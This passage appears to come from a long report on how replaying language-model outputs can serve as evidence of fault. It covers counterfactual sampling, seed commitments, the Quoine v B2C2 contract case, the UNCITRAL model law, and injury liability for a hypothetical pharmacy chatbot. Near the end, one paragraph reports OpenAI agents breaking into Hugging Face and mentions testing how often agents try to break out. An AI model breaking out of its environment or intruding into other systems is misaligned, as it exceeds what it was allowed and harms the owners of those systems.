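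One reason for investigators to use the order that the chain's server used is that it shows them what the chain's software would have done. But if an engineer had sorted the vocabulary differently before the launch, the verdict for this child could be the opposite, even though nobody would have been any more or less careful.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the problem using Pearl's distinction between asking what happens when we change a system and asking what would have happened on a particular past occasion if the system had been different. Two causal models can imply the same answers to every question of the first kind but different answers to questions of the second. To answer the second kind, we have to know exactly how chance affects the output, which the token probabilities don't specify.

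### A convention based on Gumbel noise

Chatzi and colleagues use a convention that doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, as do Ravfogel and colleagues. The sampler draws a separate random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. The chance of picking each token this way is exactly its probability.

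To find out what would have happened under different instructions, investigators keep the random numbers and change the probabilities. Suppose A's random number is 0.2 and B's is 0.5. With the original instructions, A's total is −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 and B's is −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so A wins. If the different instructions make both probabilities 0.5, the totals become −0.49 for A and −0.19 for B, so B wins. If A's random number had been 0.9, A would have won in both cases.

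This convention has an attractive property called counterfactual stability, which means that the sampler chooses the original token again unless some other token has become more likely relative to it. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the sampler chooses token A when its probability is 0.6, and a change then raises that probability to 0.7. The sampler is certain to choose A again, as we would expect when a change only favours A. Samplers based on an ordered list don't guarantee this when there are more than two tokens.

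Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve. The version generated with the same noise followed the original closely for several sentences, but then the plot changed and the sad ending became a happy one. The captain's name shouldn't matter to the plot, so even a well-chosen convention can't prevent irrelevant changes from affecting a model's output.

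If the server didn't use Gumbel noise, investigators have no Gumbel numbers to reuse, but Ravfogel and colleagues have a method for working backwards from the text to numbers that could have produced it. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the method yields a range of possible alternatives rather than one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that such token-level counterfactuals always make the original token more probable than a fresh run would. In our example, the corrected instructions give the overdose half the time in a fresh run, but five times in six if we know that the overdose happened and keep the noise.

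The company's expert would presumably prefer to quote the five in six, since it suggests that the child would probably have been hurt anyway, and the family's expert would prefer the half. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and an expert who reports only one without naming the convention misleads the audience. The change in the failure rate is a safer basis for judging the instructions because it does not depend on any of these choices.

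### Failure rates as evidence

The original seed is therefore most useful for proving that the chatbot gave the answer. Fresh-seed reruns are better evidence about the companies' conduct, because they measure the risk the companies imposed on every parent who asked. Hydari and Iqbal likewise warn that one run is often not enough to judge a system whose behaviour varies.

In the systematic version, 9,300 overdoses in 10,000 reruns are strong evidence of fault. A company that had tried the question even three times would almost certainly have gotten an overdose in reply. The fall from 9,300 to 2 strengthens the case, because it shows that someone could have removed nearly all the danger by moving a decimal point.

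The rare version gives investigators much less evidence. Suppose they delete a line from the instructions and the number of overdoses drops from 2 to 0. Even if the line had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no overdoses in the second set of reruns. They would need far more than 10,000 reruns to learn whether the line mattered.

Whether a company took enough care depends on how its failure rate compares with the rate it could reasonably have achieved, so a low rate doesn't prove that it was careful. Two chains might both have a rate of 2 in 10,000, even though one had tried everything and the other hadn't bothered to add a dose limit that would have brought its rate close to zero. Investigators can estimate what the second chain's rate would have been by adding the limit and running the model again.

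### The chain that drew the unlucky seed

Two small pharmacies could launch the same chatbot on the same day, after the same tests. Each might then have 5,000 conversations like the parent's, with a failure rate of 0.02%. The chance that a pharmacy would have no overdoses is about 37%, so one could easily poison a child while the other poisoned nobody. Would the pharmacy that poisoned a child be more blameworthy?

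The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of question famous in the 1970s under the name of moral luck. Nagel compares two drivers who have carelessly neglected their brakes. One can't stop in time when a child runs into the road, and kills the child, while the other meets no child and gets home safely. We tend to blame the first driver much more, even though the only difference between them was outside their control. Nagel thought that this tendency and the belief that luck shouldn't affect blame are both deeply held, and that we can't simply discard either.

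Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Their degree of blame, which is the responsibility each could expect before firing, is 1/10 for everyone. Similarly, only the first pharmacy caused an injury, but both had accepted the same risk before the first conversation.

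One common explanation for blaming an unlucky driver more than a lucky one is that a death may be evidence of worse driving, since we seldom know exactly how careless the lucky driver was. Replay rules out this explanation for the two pharmacies, because investigators can rerun both chatbots and confirm that their failure rates are the same. If we still blame the first pharmacy more, we are blaming it for bad luck.

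That seems unjustified, so the two pharmacies deserve the same blame for launching the chatbot, but their obligations afterwards differ. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no more than a bystander would. The first pharmacy should apologise to the family, help them and find out what happened, even if it was no more careless than the second. The second pharmacy, once it hears the news, should treat the overdose as if it had happened there.

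### Chosen seeds

Someone who reruns a model until it gives the answer they want cannot blame that answer on chance. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to advise on whether to pay a claim, and the model recommends refusal in 2% of runs. A clerk who runs it up to 100 times, stopping at the first refusal, has about an 87% chance of getting one. The insurer then files that answer with its seed. Anyone can replay it exactly, and it looks like a decision the model made by chance, although the clerk made the decision and used the model to word it.

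Exact replay can't expose this, because the chosen run is genuine. Reruns with fresh seeds would raise suspicion by showing how unusual the refusal was, but an honest clerk could also have gotten it on the first try. The best evidence is a record of the up to 99 answers the clerk threw away. The same applies to a parent who presses "regenerate" until the chatbot agrees to a larger dose, though if that takes only a few attempts, it may also reflect badly on the chain.

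Experts can also choose seeds that favor their side. In the rare version, the family's expert could try seeds until the overdose appears and present it as typical, while the chain's expert could present any of thousands of safe answers. Both sides should agree on the number of reruns and how to pick the seeds before anyone sees the results.

Companies can prevent some of this by committing to seeds in advance. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed such commitments in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) as part of a wider plan for checking automated decisions, and one of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery. To make a commitment, a company puts a secret number through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can feasibly recover the number from the code or find another number that produces the same code. When the company later reveals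 the number, anyone can check that it matches.

Each morning, the pharmacy chain could publish a code computed from a new secret, then compute each conversation's seed from that secret and the conversation's number. That way, it couldn't pick a seed after reading the parent's question. The secret has to be long, because a computer could quickly try every 32-bit number and find the one that matches the code.

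A commitment alone doesn't stop a company from trying many secrets before it publishes one. This matters if the company already knows the input, as an insurer does when it has the claim on file. To prevent this, the seed should also depend on a number the company can't predict or control, such as the result of a public lottery drawn after the commitment. The company must also number every run and account for all of them, or the clerk could submit the same claim again as a new case. It should also commit to the model and its instructions, since rewording a prompt until the answer changes works as well as changing the seed.

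### Making a difference and being at fault

Even a perfect set of reruns shows only which things made a difference. In the pharmacy case, this includes the wrong strength, the model version, the missing safeguards, the seed and the parent's decision to ask. To find fault, we also need a standard of conduct based on what a careful pharmacy chain or developer would have done in that position. That standard comes from professional practice, law and moral argument, none of which is among the five inputs.

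Something can contribute to a harm without anyone being at fault. Suppose the chain told the chatbot to keep its answers short, and reruns show that this seemingly harmless instruction raised the failure rate from nearly zero to 0.02%, because the model stopped writing out its calculation. The instruction is a cause of the overdose, but the chain wasn't careless in writing it if it tested the chatbot properly.

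Someone can also be at fault without having caused the harm. Suppose the chain skipped its tests. Investigators can run them now, on the original system, to see what the chain would have found. In the systematic version, it would have found the problem within minutes, so its failure to test helped cause the injury. In the rare version, the chain was just as careless, but 1,000 runs of the question would probably have turned up nothing, so skipping the tests probably didn't lead to this overdose.

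For agents, investigators also need to know who asked for what. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, suggests sorting each action by whether the user directly requested it, the agent inferred it from an unclear request, or the agent started it unprompted. Investigators won't be able to place some actions confidently in any of these categories. If the pharmacy agent orders ten bottles of syrup, a replay would reproduce the order whether the parent asked for ten, asked for "enough for the winter" or asked only about the price, but the difference matters a great deal in deciding who was at fault.

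### When a company has made replay impossible

Investigators will often not have a complete log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes missing records as normal in these systems, because people copy an agent's output into emails and reports without the technical details, and each of several suppliers may hold only part of the history. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes rating the replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and listing the missing evidence. The list is useful because some missing evidence matters much more than the rest.

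If only the seed is missing, investigators can still estimate the failure rate. If the hidden instructions are missing, they may never learn about the misplaced decimal point. A developer that deletes the weights prevents every kind of rerun. It would be unfair to treat these losses alike, or to presume a company was careless merely because it didn't save the seed, from which we would have learned little about its conduct.

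A company that could have kept the records but didn't at least owes an explanation. Cost is a poor excuse for a company that runs its own servers, because the records Cankaya lists take almost no effort to keep. A small pharmacy that rents its chatbot has a better excuse, but it could still have saved its own instructions to the chatbot and asked the supplier what records it keeps.

The company also owes the best substitute it can provide, such as the nearest surviving version of the model and access for outside experts to run it. Courts can force companies to hand over only what they still have. If the chain deleted its instructions after hearing about the overdose, it is reasonable to assume they would have counted against it. If it lost them in an ordinary software update before anyone complained, that assumption is too strong. Even then, the chain shouldn't benefit from the loss by insisting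 the overdose was a one-in-5,000 accident, because it has made that claim impossible to check.

Keeping everything also puts the family's privacy at risk, because the log contains a parent's questions about a child's health. The chain could keep its instructions, software versions and test results for years, since they contain nothing about the family. It could encrypt the conversations and delete them after a fixed period, as long as that gives a parent enough time to discover an injury and complain.

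## Whose knowledge counts when a machine makes a contract?

Judges in Singapore have already had to decide the legal consequences of a program always giving the same output for the same input. A trading company's software made a huge profit overnight because another company's system had broken down. Whether the trading company could keep the money depended partly on what it had known. But no human took part in the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and at what time.

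### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was, as far as the judges knew, the first case about mistakes in contracts made by trading algorithms. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer fetch prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because someone had disabled the error message.

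Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Once the cheaper offers had gone, that price came from B2C2, a company whose software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of that software, had realised that there might be no orders to use, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate at the time of the purchases was about 0.04 bitcoin.

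B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued, citing a term in the exchange's rules that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably, a court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible set of rules. Either way, Quoine had to show something about B2C2's state of mind.

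### Working backwards to the programmer

Quoine asked the judges to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor that night, where nobody would knowingly have paid 250 times the market price and B2C2 would have seen at once that something was wrong. The trial judge and four of the five appeal judges thought this artificial. The traders had chosen to let software make their contracts, without knowing whether any would be made or on what terms. They could have bargained for a right to check each trade, but they hadn't.

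At the trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender and a car-factory robot, machines with no mind of their own. The purpose behind using a blender is that of the cook who switches it on. Trading software acts long after anyone has touched it, so the judge instead considered the purpose of the programmer, who caused it to work as it did. He limited this rule to deterministic programs and left for later cases any AI that might be said to have a mind of its own.

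The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted the rule and gave a fuller argument for it:

1. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and it can only do what its programmer has programmed it to do.
2. The parties knew nothing about the trades when the software made them, so there is no point in asking what they knew at that moment.
3. The court should therefore start from the output and work backwards. If someone programmed the software to produce it, why did they do so?
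4. The answer depends on what the programmer knew, at any time from writing the program until the contract was formed.

The period in which knowledge counts has to extend beyond the programming because the programmer, or whoever runs the program, might learn about a mistake later and leave the software running to profit from it.

Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticized the trial judgment, arguing that a programmer can't know about a mistake nobody has made yet. The appeal judges replied that knowing the type of mistake is enough, much as a company can foresee overdoses without knowing which child will have one. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of that.

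Boonen passed this test. He had started with a much higher fallback price and lowered it to 50 bitcoin, then to 10. The trial judge believed that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something strange happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. He also knew nothing about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority added that the customers were wrong only in assuming that the exchange wouldn't break down, and not about a term of the contracts, because the software on both sides had set the prices as programmed. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

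### "Outworkers, not overlords"

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine reverse the trades under the rules of equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and Boonen had already answered that in his email. Mance objected that the majority's test would help the customers only if Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, or had believed that every possible trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought that people who leave their dealings to them don't thereby agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

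The main argument against Mance is that traders need to know when a deal is final. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The trial judge also listed seven precautions that Quoine had failed to take, including a limit on abnormal prices and a clause allowing it to cancel abnormal trades, which it added five months later. Mance answered that the same thing could have happened without carelessness, for instance if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He would also have refused to undo a trade at the expense of an innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin.

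His test also works equally well whether or not the software would do the same thing again, because it depends on what a person would think of the finished trade. This advantage didn't matter in this case.

### A repeatable order that nobody planned

Suppose the pharmacy chain has an agent, built on a language model, that buys its stock. One night a wholesaler's pricing software breaks down and offers cases of children's syrup at $2.40 instead of $240. The agent orders 400 cases for $960 instead of $96,000, and the wholesaler's system accepts the order. The chain always runs the agent with the same seed and fixes everything else that could affect the result, so given the same prices and stock records, the agent will always place the same order.

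The agent fits the court's definition of a deterministic program. The judges took that definition to mean that the program does only what someone programmed it to do and can't develop its own responses to new conditions. The two descriptions were nearly equivalent for B2C2's software, but only the first fits the agent. It can respond to a price list unlike any its makers imagined, and it will respond to that list in the same way each time.

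Investigators can replay the order to confirm that the agent placed it, and they can restore the correct price to see whether the order shrinks. But nobody programmed the agent to buy 400 cases at $2.40, so they can't find a programmer's reason for it. The developer's engineers set up a training process, and the chain's staff told the agent to keep the shelves stocked as cheaply as possible. Boonen could explain in court why he had lowered his price from 50 to 10, but nobody could give a similar explanation for the 400 cases.

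So the court's inference requires both a repeatable output and a person who chose the rule that produced it, for reasons a court can examine. An output can be repeatable even if no one chose its rule in this way.

Repeatability is also not necessary for a programmer's reasons to matter. If Boonen had told his software to use physical noise to add a small random amount to the fallback price, it would have offered ether for anything between 10 and 10.1 bitcoin. The software would no longer have been deterministic, but his reasons for choosing a price of about 10 would have mattered just as much.

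If a court applied the programmer test to the chain's agent anyway, the wholesaler would probably lose, because no programmer knew or intended anything relevant. B2C2 won because the judges examined its programmer's reasons and found nothing sinister, but the chain would win because there were no reasons to examine. That would reward companies for using software whose behaviour nobody had thought about. Low and Mik had similarly warned that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake.

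A language model's output can still have an author in the relevant sense. If the chain's instructions told the agent to buy as much as possible whenever a price looked like a misprint, a court could answer the majority's question without knowing anything about the seed. A court could also answer it if an employee had picked the seed because it made the agent buy up goods from a mispriced list.

### The chain's own knowledge

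Even without an author, the chain may know enough to lose the case. The majority's test covers what whoever runs the program knows, up to the moment of the contract. If the chain's staff had seen the agent exploit another supplier's misprint in the spring and left it running to profit from the next one, they would be in a much worse position than Boonen. It could also count against the chain if the agent had often placed oversized orders when tested on price lists with obvious errors.

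Dhanoa (2021) argues in *Making Mistakes with Machines* that the Singapore courts reached the right result but were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. This made little difference to B2C2, because Boonen was both its programmer and a director, but it would matter a great deal to a company that rents its software. The chain's buyers know what a case of syrup costs, while the developer's engineers may never have heard of the wholesaler.

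Dhanoa would also borrow a test from American contract law to ask first whether a party has accepted the risk of what its software might do. To illustrate the risk, Dhanoa imagines a programmer whose spouse says, "Pick up a loaf of bread. If they have eggs, pick up a dozen." The shop has eggs, so the programmer comes home with thirteen loaves. B2C2's software was literal in this way. A language model would probably buy one loaf and a dozen eggs, so someone who uses such a model accepts a different risk, that it will usually do something sensible but sometimes do something nobody asked for.

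A language model can also write down what looks like knowledge. Suppose the agent's log contains the sentence "This price is probably an error, so order the maximum now." The chain then had a written warning in its own records, and it could have set up the agent to show such warnings to a buyer before ordering. That is a good reason to hold that the chain should have known about the mistake, and a court can accept it without settling whether a machine can know anything. It would be harder to justify saying that the agent knew and that its knowledge belongs to the chain, because a model's stated reasons may have had no effect on what it did.

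### Two attempts to draw the line

Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, takes up the cases that the Singapore judges left open. He calls a neural network non-deterministic if it keeps adjusting its weights after its owner puts it into service, because it may respond differently to the same input at different times. He counts a network that has stopped learning as deterministic, since its weights are fixed and the same input should in theory give the same output. He expects that people who make a mistake when dealing with a non-deterministic system will struggle to prove that its owner actually knew about the mistake. He therefore asks whether courts should make it easier to show that the owner acted unconscionably or should have known.

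This line puts the chain's agent on the same side as B2C2's fallback price. Yet Tan also writes that each step of a deterministic algorithm traces back to a programmer's decision. That isn't necessarily true of a network that has stopped learning, because its weights can be fixed without anyone having chosen them. He also points out that, apart from any continued learning, the relationships between a network's inputs can be too complex for people to follow. That difficulty remains when the weights and the seed are fixed, so the owner of a frozen network may be just as hard to question about its behaviour as the owner of one that is still learning.

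*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes non-deterministic algorithms as ones that can develop responses independent of their initial programming. This definition comes closer to what matters, which is whether anyone planned the response. But under it the chain's agent could count as non-deterministic even though it never varies, so the word is a poor name for the category. A judge who heard an engineer call the agent "deterministic" and a law professor call it "non-deterministic" might not realise that both were right.

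Their proposal works better than their definition. They would rely less on the law of mistake and more on unconscionability, and they recommend two statutory versions of it. Australian consumer law lets a court examine a business's "system of conduct" without identifying a wronged individual. An American rule lets a court weigh the unfairness of the bargaining against the unfairness of the terms, so very harsh terms can make up for weaker evidence about the bargaining. Neither requires proof that a programmer had a guilty mind. Rerunning the agent with fresh seeds would provide useful evidence of a system of conduct, because it shows how the agent treats suppliers in general.

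It is less clear that unconscionability would help the wholesaler. In a case about a deed of trust, the Singapore Court of Appeal required that the other party exploit a serious weakness in the victim, such as poverty and ignorance or mental infirmity. It left open whether such a narrow test applies to mistakes. A large wholesaler with a broken pricing system would have trouble meeting the test, but a sick customer who agreed to a ruinous price in a conversation with a chatbot might meet it.

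Cheong and Zou also describe a middle position suggested by Vincent Ooi, who would place the risk of software failure on the party that uses the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. The wholesaler would normally bear the loss from its own software's failure, but not if the chain insisted on buying 400 cases at 1% of the usual price. This seems the most sensible answer to the example, and it doesn't depend on the seed.

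### A model law for both kinds of system

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 1(2), an automated system may operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner", and the rules apply to both. The official guide defines a deterministic system just as the Singapore judges did, but also calls it a "rule-based system". The chain's agent shows why these aren't the same. The mistake does little harm here, because no rule in the model law depends on which kind of system a company uses.

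Article 7 determines whose act the order was. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide, relevant factors include who put the system into service, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The chain would find it hard to deny that the order was its own. But the chain wouldn't automatically have to pay for the syrup or be entitled to keep it, because Article 7 leaves the consequences to other law.

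The drafters considered a separate rule about state of mind. One suggestion was to look for state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put the system into operation. They dropped the idea because legal systems vary so much, and left the question to judges. The suggestion would have suited the chain's agent better than the programmer test does, since people at the chain decided what the agent could buy, how much it could spend and whether anyone would check.

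Article 8, which countries can leave out, deals with unexpected acts. One party can't rely on what the other party's system did if two conditions are met:

- The party whose system it was could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The party that wants to rely on the act knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other did not expect it.

This resembles Mance's approach more than the majority's, because it doesn't require anyone to have designed software to exploit a mistake. If the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected its software to offer syrup at $2.40, the chain would probably lose the bargain, because any buyer in its business would recognise the price as an error. But Article 8 doesn't specify when the chain must have been able to recognise it. Everyone at the chain was asleep when the order was placed, so a court that considered only that moment would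 face the same difficulty as the judges in Singapore. The case would be easy if the court considered the next morning, when the chain insisted on delivery.

The parties can also agree that Article 8 won't apply. Both sides in the Singapore trades had accepted an exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible. If a court had read that rule as an agreement to exclude Article 8, B2C2 could have relied on the trades even under the model law.

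## Who is liable when a replayable output injures someone?

The companies in the Singapore case had accepted the exchange's rules before they traded, and only money was at stake. The child in the pharmacy case had agreed to nothing and ended up in hospital. Her family would have to rely on injury law, which allows claims for negligence and for strict product liability. To prove negligence, they must show that a company was careless. Under strict product liability, they must show that its product was defective, and the company may then have to pay even if it was careful.

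### Suing for carelessness

The details differ between countries, but to win a negligence claim the family must usually prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this carelessness caused the injury, and that this kind of injury was foreseeable.

The duty is easy to establish against the pharmacy chain, which offered to answer parents' questions about medicines. The developer may also owe a duty, despite never having dealt with the family. In 1916 a New York court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer.

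To decide whether a company was careless, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

> B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose one parent in ten follows the chatbot's advice when it recommends an overdose, and the average injury costs $50,000. In the rare version, five million conversations produce about 1,000 overdose answers, 100 injuries and $5 million in losses, or one dollar per conversation. If a dose limit costs $50,000 to build and run, that is one cent per conversation. (These figures are invented too.) The chain's lawyer might object that nobody spends $50,000 to save one parent from a one-dollar risk, but the limit protects all five million.

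Fresh-seed reruns are useful here because they give the court an estimate of P, which it would otherwise have to guess.

The fourth part of the claim is usually easy to prove. As in the moral argument about foresight, it requires only that the companies could have foreseen the kind of harm, and they could certainly have foreseen that a chatbot might get a child's dose wrong.

### Would more care have saved this child?

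Causation is harder, because the family usually has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The simplest case is the missing dose limit. Investigators can check whether the limit would have blocked the answer the parent received. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer, so randomness in its sampling doesn't affect the result.

Changing the chain's instructions is different, because reusing a seed with new instructions gives results that depend on an arbitrary convention. But the failure rates still set limits on the answer. If the rate was p with the careless instructions and would have been q with careful ones, then the share of overdoses that care would have prevented is at least

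> (p − q) / p

In the systematic version, correcting the misplaced decimal point cut the overdose rate from 93% to 0.02%. At most 0.02 of every 93 overdoses could have happened anyway, so the probability that the correction would have saved this child is more than 99.9%, whichever convention the experts use. In the earlier example, better instructions cut the rate from 60% to 50%. There the formula gives only one in six, though the true share could be anything up to five in six, and the family might well fail to prove causation.

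The formula gives more than one half whenever care would have cut the rate by more than half. American courts have used much the same rule in cases about drugs and chemicals, where nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway.

This also affects which kind of carelessness the family should complain about. In the rare version, skipping the tests probably made no difference, but leaving out the dose limit almost certainly did.

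### Blaming the machine or the user

California does not let a company argue that its staff did nothing wrong because the chatbot produced the overdose by itself. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* quotes her, as the bill's author, on cases in which AI had drawn children into self-harm or suicide.

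The section doesn't make anyone liable. The family still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and the companies may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. Suppose the defendants' expert shows that the chatbot would have given the right dose with almost any other seed, and that nobody chose this one. If the defendants argue from this that only the chatbot is responsible, they are making the forbidden argument, but attributing the harm to a random number instead of the machine's will. If they use the same reruns to argue that the failure was too rare to foresee, section 1714.46 allows them to make that argument. So Matthias's responsibility gap could survive in a Californian negligence case, because the makers' inability to foresee what a machine would do can still be a defence,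 even though the machine's autonomy no longer is.

California's own suit against OpenAI may show how much that distinction matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If section 1714.46 applies, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it can argue that no one could have foreseen the attack. An exact replay of the agents' steps would do little to settle that question. Rerunning the same test many times would be more useful, because it could show how often the agents tried to break out and what OpenAI might have learned beforehand.

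The developer and others in the chain can use evidence of each other's fault to shift blame, and any of them might also try to blame the user. A Munich court rejected such an attempt in a copyright case in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs they asked for. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and ran the models, while the simple prompts did little to shape the result. The court also concluded that the models contained the lyrics, and thought it irrelevant that they contained them only as probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

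The court reached this conclusion without a seed, because ordinary prompts were enough to bring back the lyrics. That is closer to a high failure rate than to an exact replay. The parent also asked an ordinary question. Someone who rewrote a prompt fifty times to get a dangerous dose out of the chatbot would have a much weaker case.

### Is an unlucky draw a defect?

Strict liability began as a way to compensate people for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, such as an exploding bottle. American law now divides product defects into three types. The tests below follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute.

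| Type of defect | Test | What replay can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful its maker was | Running the logged inputs on a reference copy of the model |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product isn't reasonably safe | Fresh-seed reruns with and without the alternative |
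| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product isn't reasonably safe | Very little, since reruns can't show whether the parent would have heeded a warning |

If an AI recommends an overdose in one of every 5,000 answers, that answer at first looks like a manufacturing defect. When one bottle in 5,000 explodes, the bottler is liable for the injuries it causes, even if its inspections are the best in the industry. The victim's family can similarly argue that they received the one bad answer in 5,000.

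But a bad bottle is physically different from the good ones. This parent used the same weights, instructions and settings as the thousands of parents who got the right dose. The sampler also worked as designed, since it is meant to pick an unlikely token now and then. Exact replay can support the chain on this point. If the developer's reference copy also outputs 50 millilitres when given the same five inputs, the chain's copy was not faulty. If the reference copy outputs 5, the chain's file of weights may have been corrupted or one of its chips may have been faulty, and the family has good evidence of a manufacturing defect.

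In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld makes a similar distinction for self-driving cars. He expects manufacturers to be strictly liable when broken hardware or a programming error makes a car malfunction. If a car crashes while working as designed, the victim would have to show that the design was not reasonably safe or that the warnings were inadequate.

A design claim fits the rare overdose better, because somebody chose to sample and set the temperature. A lower temperature would have made the overdose far rarer, and a dose limit would have prevented it at any temperature. Investigators can test both alternatives on the original system, which is far easier than rebuilding a car to test a different brake.

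Compensation is harder to win if the pharmacy chain has already adopted every reasonable alternative design and its chatbot still recommends an overdose. Under the Restatement's definitions, that overdose comes from neither a manufacturing defect nor a design defect. The test for design defects is so close to negligence that the child would go without compensation, even though strict liability was invented for cases like this. California law is more generous, because since 1978 its courts have also accepted a design claim if a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Parents surely expect a pharmacy not to recommend ten times the safe dose. However, judges reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can assess from experience, and they may not think chatbots qualify.

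### Software or information?

The chain could also argue that product liability doesn't apply because a sentence harmed the child. Courts have usually refused to treat the contents of books as products. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that listed the time for leaving grated horseradish on the skin as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, although the mistake was very similar to a misplaced decimal point.

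Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, the American judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case will not establish whether the app was defective.

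If other courts follow this approach, the pharmacy family should base their claim on the missing dose limit rather than the false sentence. Reruns would help them show how the software behaves by measuring how often it fails, whereas the sentence alone looks like a misprint.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products makes a similar distinction. It counts software as a product, and expressly includes AI systems and software used over the internet, but its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The better view is that the software computed the dose recommendation when the parent asked, and the preamble mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". The chain could argue that the recommendation is information, and even that an answer anyone can call up word for word is like a page in an e-book, so a court will have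 to decide.

### Defects under the European directive

The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date from 10 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a company substantially modifies a chatbot, for instance through an update, the chatbot counts as newly placed on the market, so a log of model versions could show which law applies to an answer.

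Both companies could be liable. The developer made the model, which is a component of the chatbot, and the chain put its name on the chatbot, which is enough to make it a manufacturer. The family could claim the whole sum from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves afterwards. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the chain's chatbot. In the systematic version, the developer would rely on the rerun in which correcting the chain's instructions removed nearly all the overdoses.

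The directive has a single test for defects, so nobody has to decide whether an unlucky draw is a matter of manufacturing or design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Several details matter for the chatbot:

- A warning to check the label can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
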